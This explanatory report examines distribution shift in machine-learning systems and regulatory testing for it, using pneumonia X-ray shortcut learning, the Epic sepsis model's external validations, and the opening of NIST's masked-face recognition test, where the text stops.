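# How AI systems respond to shifts in data and context, and how regulators can test for it

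## What a shift in data or context is, and why it lowers quality

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test an AI system and the data it receives in use. For example, patients may be older, cameras may be newer, a disease may be rarer, or users may phrase their requests differently or write in another language. The system keeps returning answers in the same form, but more of them are wrong. This especially matters to regulators because the evidence for a product's accuracy often comes from a single dataset collected at one time, and the product is then used in places where the data are different.

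A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program adjusts them until the function's outputs match the recorded answers in a large set of examples. A model that diagnoses disease from X-rays therefore isn't given a rule by its developers. It relies on whatever regularities in the examples help to reproduce the answers, whether or not they make medical sense. Developers hold back part of the data, called the test set, and score the finished model on it. The score shows how well the model handles new cases from the same source. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) warns that this score often fails to carry over to the clinic, where the data differ. Splitting the data at random does not solve the problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee,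 2026) notes that the same artefact can end up in both parts, in which case the model scores well without having the competence its makers claim.

### The kinds of shift

Write x for the input (an image, a patient's record, a loan application) and y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

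P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each outcome occurs. P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, derives the three classic shifts from this equation. In each, one factor changes while the factor it is multiplied by stays fixed. Subgroup shift and context change are defined more loosely, but they are also needed in practice.

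| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the frequency of inputs | $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer for each input | A plant-identification app built on summer photographs receives pictures taken in snow |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, the frequency of outcomes | $P(x \mid y)$, the look of each outcome | A tool that tells flu from a cold stays in service from January to July |
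| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer for the same input | $P(x)$ | A price estimator for used diesel cars runs on after a city bans them from its centre |
| Subgroup shift | The share of each group | The cases within each group | A speech recogniser built mostly on young voices goes into care homes |
| Context change | The circumstances of use | The task | A driver dictates to her phone the question that she used to type |

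Quality falls for a different reason in each case. Under covariate shift, the right answer for a given input does not change, so a model that had learned the true relation between inputs and answers everywhere would lose nothing. Real models fit that relation well only where training examples were plentiful. Castro and colleagues hold that a predictor carries over when only the make-up of the population changes, with two provisos: an overly simple model may have fitted its approximations to the old population, and nothing guarantees a model's behaviour on kinds of input absent from its training data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, indicates the size of the loss. The best algorithm in a 2019 challenge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the separate diagnoses) of 82.0% on a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on a dataset closer to the variety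 of cases seen in the clinic. It did especially poorly on diagnoses absent from training.

Label shift works through the base rate. By Bayes' rule

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

so when a disease becomes rarer, the same X-ray ought to receive a lower probability of disease, even though diseased lungs look as they always did. In the example that *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) offers, prevention lowers the chance of infection while the signs of illness in an infected person remain what they were. A model that keeps the old base rate will overstate the risk. This is the most tractable of the shifts: *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls a difference in disease frequency the most obvious one between hospitals, and an easy one to correct for, at least in simple linear models.

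In concept shift, the rule a model has learned no longer holds. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) write in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* that a model trained on COVID-19 deaths from before vaccines would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards. If vaccination is not among the model's inputs, the same scan now corresponds to a different risk, and nothing in the scan shows the change. The same problem arises when two hospitals grade the same image by different standards. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for differences in grading other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling the data.

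Subgroup shift is easiest to see with the dog-or-cat classifier in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023). Its training photographs show mostly Labradors and beagles, and in use it receives chihuahuas and pit bulls. Every one of the new pictures is an ordinary picture of a dog. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the old and the new data as two mixtures of the same groups:

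$$P_{\text{old}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{new}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Here P_g stands for the cases in group g, and only the shares change, from α to β.

The equation has no separate factor for a change in context. Mukundan and colleagues cover it under external validity, which is whether the evidence for a system applies to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows of its actual use. Several such changes can occur together, as they did for a chest X-ray system at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that the system's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal images it finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, was 0.831 in the training setting and 0.653 in the hospital. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training data and 27.9% of the hospital's test set. The hospital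 used only one of the two X-ray technologies in the training data. Many of the misses were rib and collarbone fractures, which appeared in 0.46% of the training images. The system was also judged against the reports of radiologists who may have known things about their patients that the images did not show. The paper does not estimate how much each of these causes lowered the score.

Finding the cause of a shift matters because different causes need different remedies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) points out that adjusting a model for a changed disease rate can badly damage it when the real cause is a new scanner. Shifts probably have several causes at once in most cases. For example, *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 cases in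 the test set from the model's original university were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second university and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Patients' age and ethnicity also differed.

### Two calculations in which the model stays the same

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier finds. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. A doctor who receives an alert needs a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. It depends on the prevalence π, the share of people who have the disease:

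$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill, it correctly flags 160 of the ill people and falsely flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones. This means 67% of its alerts (160 of 240) are correct. In a place where only 20 in 1,000 people are ill, it correctly flags 16 and falsely flags 98, so only 14% of its alerts (16 of 114) are correct. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, from 88.0% to 89.8%, because the classifier is right more often about healthy people and there are more of them. A manufacturer who reported only accuracy would therefore report an improvement, even though a much smaller share of alerts is correct.

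The calculation assumes that ill people look the same in both places. If the second place sees milder cases, sensitivity will probably fall as well.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a detector on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images showed pneumonia, and also tested it at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the detector found 95% of cases. Specificity was poor at both sites, 25% at NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai. The positive predictive value was 1.5% at NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai. Flagging every image would have been right about 1.2% and 34.2% of the time, so most of the apparent quality at Mount Sinai came from the higher rate of pneumonia among its patients.

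The second calculation concerns groups. A system is 95% accurate on group A and 75% accurate on group B. If 90% of its users belong to A, its overall accuracy is

$$0.90\times 95\%+0.10\times 75\%=93\%$$

and if the mix becomes 40% A and 60% B, it is

$$0.40\times 95\%+0.60\times 75\%=83\%$$

Errors have risen from 7 to 17 in every hundred without any change in the model. A regulator who knows the accuracy for each group can calculate the overall accuracy for any future mix, provided that the groups themselves don't change. The 93% figure alone is not enough for that calculation. Overall accuracy can also stay high when a model fails completely on a small group. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest group made up 506 of 167,093 training images. In a test set with the same mix, getting every image in that group wrong would lower a model's overall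 accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

### Shortcut learning

Sometimes a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the 2018 pneumonia study is a standard demonstration. That study tested image classifiers of its period, but shortcut learning still occurs.

Zech and colleagues assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together and measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. When the NIH and Mount Sinai images were tested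 separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's, both lower than its score on the two together.

AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. Most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and most images without it came from NIH. Based on the study's prevalence figures, roughly three in four such pairs in the pooled test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank these pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs. To check this, Zech and colleagues ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone, ignoring the images, and got an AUROC of 0.861.

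The images contained enough information for the network to tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

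These findings show that a network could use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. To test whether networks do this, the researchers built training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network became worse at detecting pneumonia even though its internal score rose to 0.899, and its Indiana score fell to 0.641.

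The study has weaknesses. Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 0.815 could plausibly be between 0.745 and 0.885, and Mount Sinai's labels included merely possible cases of pneumonia more readily than the others did. Networks trained on one hospital's data also did not do measurably worse in Indiana than at that hospital. Later work still supports the general concern. Huang and colleagues report that models during the pandemic could learn the patient's position instead of the disease, because staff X-ray severely ill patients lying down, and that pooling data from several hospitals again allowed a model to recognise the hospital. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% lost accuracy on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more of AUROC. Performance can also drop within a single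 institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) saw a COVID-19 classifier fall from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution.

### What a statistical test reports

Suppose a hospital compares last month's images with the reference data, the data on which the manufacturer measured the claimed performance. The two sets will differ somewhat by chance. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution, computes a number for how far apart they are, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a limit.

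The limit sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the test reports a change when there is none. At the usual 5%, a weekly test on unchanged data will produce two or three false alarms a year. Power is how often the test detects a change of a given size. It grows with the size of the change and the number of cases, and also depends on which aspect of the data the test compares. In simulations with 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues found that a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features that trained networks extracted from the images detected at least 80%. The output test did better on changes in disease frequency. When the researchers altered the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, the output test detected fewer than 5% of the changes, about as many as a test with a 5% false alarm rate would report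 on unchanged data.

A manufacturer's statement that its monitoring has found no drift is of little use unless the manufacturer also reports how large a drift had to be for the test to detect it, and how many cases the test used.

### Changed data, changed performance and harm

People often take an alarm of this kind as news that the product has got worse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, keep the two matters apart by giving each its own null hypothesis:

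$$H_0^{\text{data}}:\;P_{\text{old}}=P_{\text{new}}\qquad\qquad H_0^{\text{performance}}:\;M_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{new}}\le\tau$$

M is a measure of performance such as accuracy, and τ is the largest drop that users will accept. Somebody has to choose τ, and for a medical product this is a clinical decision. A test of the inputs can run on unlabelled data, but the performance test needs the right answers for the new cases, which come late, cost money or never arrive.

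Detecting a shift in the data is not a substitute for measuring performance, or the reverse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representation of images in two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any output beyond rounding error. A monitor on the representation raised the alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs in none. Under 30 ordinary alterations of the images, such as blur, noise and rotation, the first monitor raised the alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%. Both classifiers had failed the researchers' own minimum standard for accuracy on this dataset, so the experiment is evidence about how monitors behave, but not about how safe any product is. A monitor can also miss a harmful shift. Concept shift does not change P(x), so a monitor that checks only inputs will not detect it even when the answers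 become wrong. Steady performance does not prove that the data is unchanged either. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which followed chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19, concludes that performance alone is a poor proxy for drift.

Harm to people is separate from a fall in performance and depends on what somebody does with the output. Badea and colleagues use the word "harm" more narrowly, for a fall in a performance measure. Huang and colleagues want developers to pair each output with a specific action and to estimate the net benefit of taking it. A hospital's warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could miss more cases than before without hurting anybody if doctors had already begun treating the patients it missed. The first calculation above shows that the reverse can also happen. Sensitivity and specificity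 stayed the same, yet in the second place 98 healthy people in every 1,000 receive an alert, with the follow-up tests and worry it brings, to detect 16 who are ill.

### When a regulator can act

Before a system is sold, a regulator can ask for external validation, which means testing the finished system on data from a place or period that wasn't used to build it. The regulator can also ask for results by group, and for stress tests that deliberately change one condition and measure how far performance falls. Some rules already address this kind of testing. Mukundan and colleagues cite the EU AI Act's articles on testing and data quality, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework, which addresses demonstrating validity before deployment.

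The second occasion is a change to the product. When the manufacturer retrains the model or extends it to a new scanner, the old results are no longer good evidence of how it performs, and a better average offers little reassurance. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that existing methods made models more robust to some kinds of subgroup shift but not others. They also found that improving accuracy for the worst-served group could worsen other measures, such as worst-case precision.

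The third is the period of use, when the patients, equipment and habits around the product change even though the manufacturer has altered nothing. Only monitoring can catch a shift then. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that in the EU, manufacturers must monitor their medical devices. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

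## A sepsis warning model in different hospitals and in the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Epic Systems, a US company whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Because so many hospitals ran the same product, researchers could compare its results across hospitals and count its alerts when COVID-19 arrived.

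### One set of weights for every hospital

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. A model of this type multiplies each item x in a patient's record by a weight b, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Epic fitted the weights to pooled records of past patients from three health systems that it has not named, and the weights then stayed fixed. The penalty keeps the weights smaller during fitting, which makes the model less likely to rely on chance patterns. The model outputs a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score at which its staff receive an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) gives Epic's recommended range for this alert threshold as 5 to 8.

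The University of Michigan's hospitals were not among the three health systems, so a test there counts as external validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%).

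The model found 843 cases of sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In all but 183 of those cases, the patient received antibiotics on time anyway. The model therefore flagged 38 patients for every one whom it could have helped doctors treat sooner.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It argued that each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for itself, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Epic has a point about the number of alerts, since a higher threshold would have reduced it. But a higher threshold would also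 have missed at least as many cases of sepsis, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC.

### More alerts from fewer patients

The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, when nurses were reporting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems and aligned the records by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. It used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

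Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and the model produced 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and was 23% two weeks later. It generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied among smaller ones.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone, and this alone raises the share. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would make 14%. This doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day, which most likely occurred because the new patients were sicker.

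The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Epic model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. If that is right, a regulator who tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have seen no reason for a hospital to pause the product, even though the inputs had shifted and Michigan's nurses had more alerts than they could use. Even correct alerts can be a poor guide in such a period. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is viral.

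### Why the results fell short of the vendor's figures

Sepsis has no single test, so somebody has to decide which patients had it and when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of two federal agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic's quoted reply was about thresholds and tuning.

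Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing matters by scoring the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They changed only which of its predictions they counted each time.

| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
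| Those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the patients and the model are the same in every row. Epic's published range lies between the first row and the second, so much of the gap between Epic and Michigan may come from the choice of what to measure. An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, so before doctors had begun to act, the model gave them no useful information about who would develop sepsis.

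One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics. Doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection, so the score can rise after the doctor has recognised the problem. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the input. In 85% of the Michigan sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. Becker's Hospital Review reported on a separate study of data from 2019 and 2020, which found that the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised it and acted on it.

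Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because less data is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 is smaller than the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, which suggests that reliance on doctors' behaviour accounts for part of Epic's drop.

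Using antibiotic orders as an input also makes a model harder to transfer to other hospitals. The weight it gives those orders reflects how doctors in three health systems prescribed. Where doctors give antibiotics more freely, or as a precaution before surgery, the same order is weaker evidence of sepsis, and a fixed weight cannot adjust. This is concept shift, and it resembles the case of the pneumonia detector that could use the hospital as a clue.

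*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023) examined the model's performance in nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other symptoms of very sick people.

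*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for each hospital. In the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. In the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. The AUROC was not always lower where sepsis was more common. One hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60, while another with 8.2% reached 0.70. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of cancer from that of general frailty.

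Research on a different sepsis model supports the explanation. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. Still, the level of lactate in the blood was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis across all nine hospital services.

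A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower AUROC, but it raises the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. At Michigan, where 6.6% of patients had sepsis, version 1 had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, which gives a positive predictive value of 12%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the value would be 7% at a hospital with a sepsis rate of 4.0% and 21% at one with a rate of 12.1%. In the nine-hospital study, the model ranked patients less well at the hospitals with the most sepsis, so those hospitals would not have seen the full increase.

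Patel and colleagues pooled the outside tests of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 that does not overlap with Epic's range. They attribute 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of performance at any one hospital. The evidence is also narrower than the 11 results suggest, because nine come from one hospital network and the other two both come from Michigan, over overlapping periods. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two county emergency departments, and the 2026 study discussed next lists it among several validations that found the model performed poorly.

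Vendor figures are sometimes close to what researchers find. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, and the company had reported 0.80. For Epic's end-of-life index, they found 0.76, well below the company's 0.89. A reader could not have told from Epic's documents alone which of the company's two figures was accurate.

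### A version tuned to each hospital

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It's a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. More importantly for this subject, a hospital can now tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

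*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model before switching it on. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold that would have caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
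|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The difference between Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 and the 0.63 of 2021 should not be attributed to the new model, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of these visitors are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Version 1 continued to run silently in the background, so the fair comparison is between the two versions on the same encounters. On those encounters, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between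 0.07 and 0.14, and version 2 did better at every site.

It also seems to have largely overcome the problem with treatment. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no fall in the AUROC under the definition used in training when they removed scores from after orders for cultures or antibiotics. However, removing scores from after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

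How much local tuning contributed to the improvement is unknown. Epic changed the type of model and the handling of sepsis cases at the same time, and all four sites had tuned their models, so nobody measured version 2 without tuning. Performance also still differed between hospitals after tuning. The two sites consisting only of large referral hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, had the lowest AUROCs, consistent with the nine-hospital study. Local tuning also relies on past data, so a hospital that tuned its model in 2019 would have had no COVID-19 patients to include.

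The 60% figure leaves out some sepsis cases. In the first hour, version 2 gives no reliable score until a blood count result is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, at the same thresholds the model found about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

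The alerts were also live, so they could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, orders that are part of the study's definition of sepsis. This could make the model look more accurate than it is. The rate of sepsis at the four sites stayed close to its earlier level, which makes a large effect less likely. The same definition leaves out untreated patients with sepsis, whom a warning system might help most.

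Dutta and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by running version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. The model scored 198,494 encounters in 2024. The researchers then applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores.

| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
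|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; Epic trained version 2 on it | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The same model's AUROC varies by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but the share of correct alerts is not the highest under that definition, because fewer patients meet it. A company that could choose its definition after seeing the results could thereby choose its headline figure. The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department, the group in which most of the sepsis occurred.

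None of these figures shows that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests alerts from an Epic sepsis model do. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the count, which would lower the odds even if the alerts saved no lives.

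### Why a single alert threshold would fail

If a regulator set one alert score for the whole country, its effects would differ between hospitals, as the table of four health systems shows. With the threshold at 37, Emory would find 60% of its sepsis cases and Michigan would find fewer. With the threshold at 14, Michigan would find 60%, and Emory would find at least as many but with more false alarms than at 37.

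This can happen even where the model ranks patients well, because AUROC depends only on their order. Write s(x) for a patient's score. For any function h that always increases,

$$P\big(s(x_{\text{sepsis}})>s(x_{\text{other}})\big)=P\big(h(s(x_{\text{sepsis}}))>h(s(x_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

so stretching or squeezing all the scores leaves AUROC as it was. Take an invented case in which three patients with sepsis at hospital A score 20, 30 and 40, and three others score 6, 10 and 14. Hospital B has the same kinds of patients, but its model gives each of them half the score. Both models rank perfectly. An alert threshold of 18 catches all three sepsis cases at A and only one of them at B.

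Local tuning makes such differences likely, since each hospital's model learns its own scale. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even within their group of hospitals, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

Setting each hospital's alert threshold to reach the same sensitivity would be better than using the same score everywhere, but the workload would still differ. At 60% sensitivity, about one alert in eight was correct at Michigan, compared with one in four in Oregon. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. These figures count each patient once. If staff treated every high score as an alert, they would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for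 each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### What a regulator could require, and who would pay

Epic's figures for version 1 came from three unnamed organisations, and only Epic's customers can read the document that contains them. A regulator could require external validation at several named sites that supplied no data for the model, including at least one large referral hospital, one community hospital and one hospital that mainly serves poorer patients. The vendor would publish results for each site, because an average would have hidden the two hospitals where version 1 was barely better than chance. Each result should include the definition of sepsis, the rate of sepsis, the alert threshold, the sensitivity and positive predictive value at that threshold, and the number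 of patients excluded. The regulator should set the definition of sepsis in advance and count only scores from before treatment began.

When each hospital tunes a model, external validation can only show that the method tends to work. The tuned model is a new model, so it needs local validation, a test on the patients of the hospital that will use it. The silent run at Mass General Brigham is a workable pattern. The hospital matches the model's inputs to its own records, tunes the model on older data, and runs it for some months without showing anyone the scores. Before the alerts go live, it should compare the scores with what happened to the patients and set its threshold. It should then confirm the threshold on later patients, because Wong, Currey and colleagues could find their 60% thresholds only with hindsight.

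The length of the silent run depends on the number of sepsis cases. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of five percentage points this comes to 369. Oregon and MetroHealth would each reach that number in about three months, since MetroHealth has less sepsis but many more patients. The two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham together had 102 cases in five and a half months, so they would need about 20 months even if they pooled their patients. Epic also recommends at least 35,000 encounters for the tuning itself. A regulator could allow small hospitals to pool their data with similar ones, or to accept a wider margin if they say so.

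A model that passes a check before launch can still fail in the next pandemic. Hospitals therefore also need to monitor it during use and give a named person the authority to pause its alerts, as Michigan paused its own.

Hospitals currently pay most of the cost of validating and monitoring these models. Patel and colleagues advise them to run the models silently first and to budget for local validation and continued monitoring, but don't give a cost figure. The work requires analysts who know the hospital's records and clinicians who can review cases by hand. Requiring validation at named sites would shift part of the cost to the vendor, who could spread it over hundreds of customers and would probably recover some of it through higher prices. Hospitals would still be responsible for local checks unless the regulator also required the vendor to supply the software and staff for them.

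Staff also have to deal with the alerts for as long as the model is in use. At a threshold of 9, version 2 would have flagged about 42,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham during the study, or 250 a day. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each one, the checks would take 21 hours of nursing time a day across nine hospitals, and roughly nine in ten would find no sepsis.

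## A government stress test of face recognition with masks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measures the accuracy of face recognition software that companies send to it. When travellers began wearing masks in 2020, NIST tested how well pre-pandemic software recognised masked faces. This is a particularly clear example of a stress test because NIST could change the mask and keep everything else the same. In the sepsis studies, patients, hospitals and definitions often differed at the same time, so researchers could rarely tell how much each one mattered.

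The test covered one-to-one verification, the kind of check that a passport gate or a phone with face unlock performs. The software turns each of two photographs into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, and scores how similar the two templates are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports that both photographs show the same person.

### The same photographs with and without a mask

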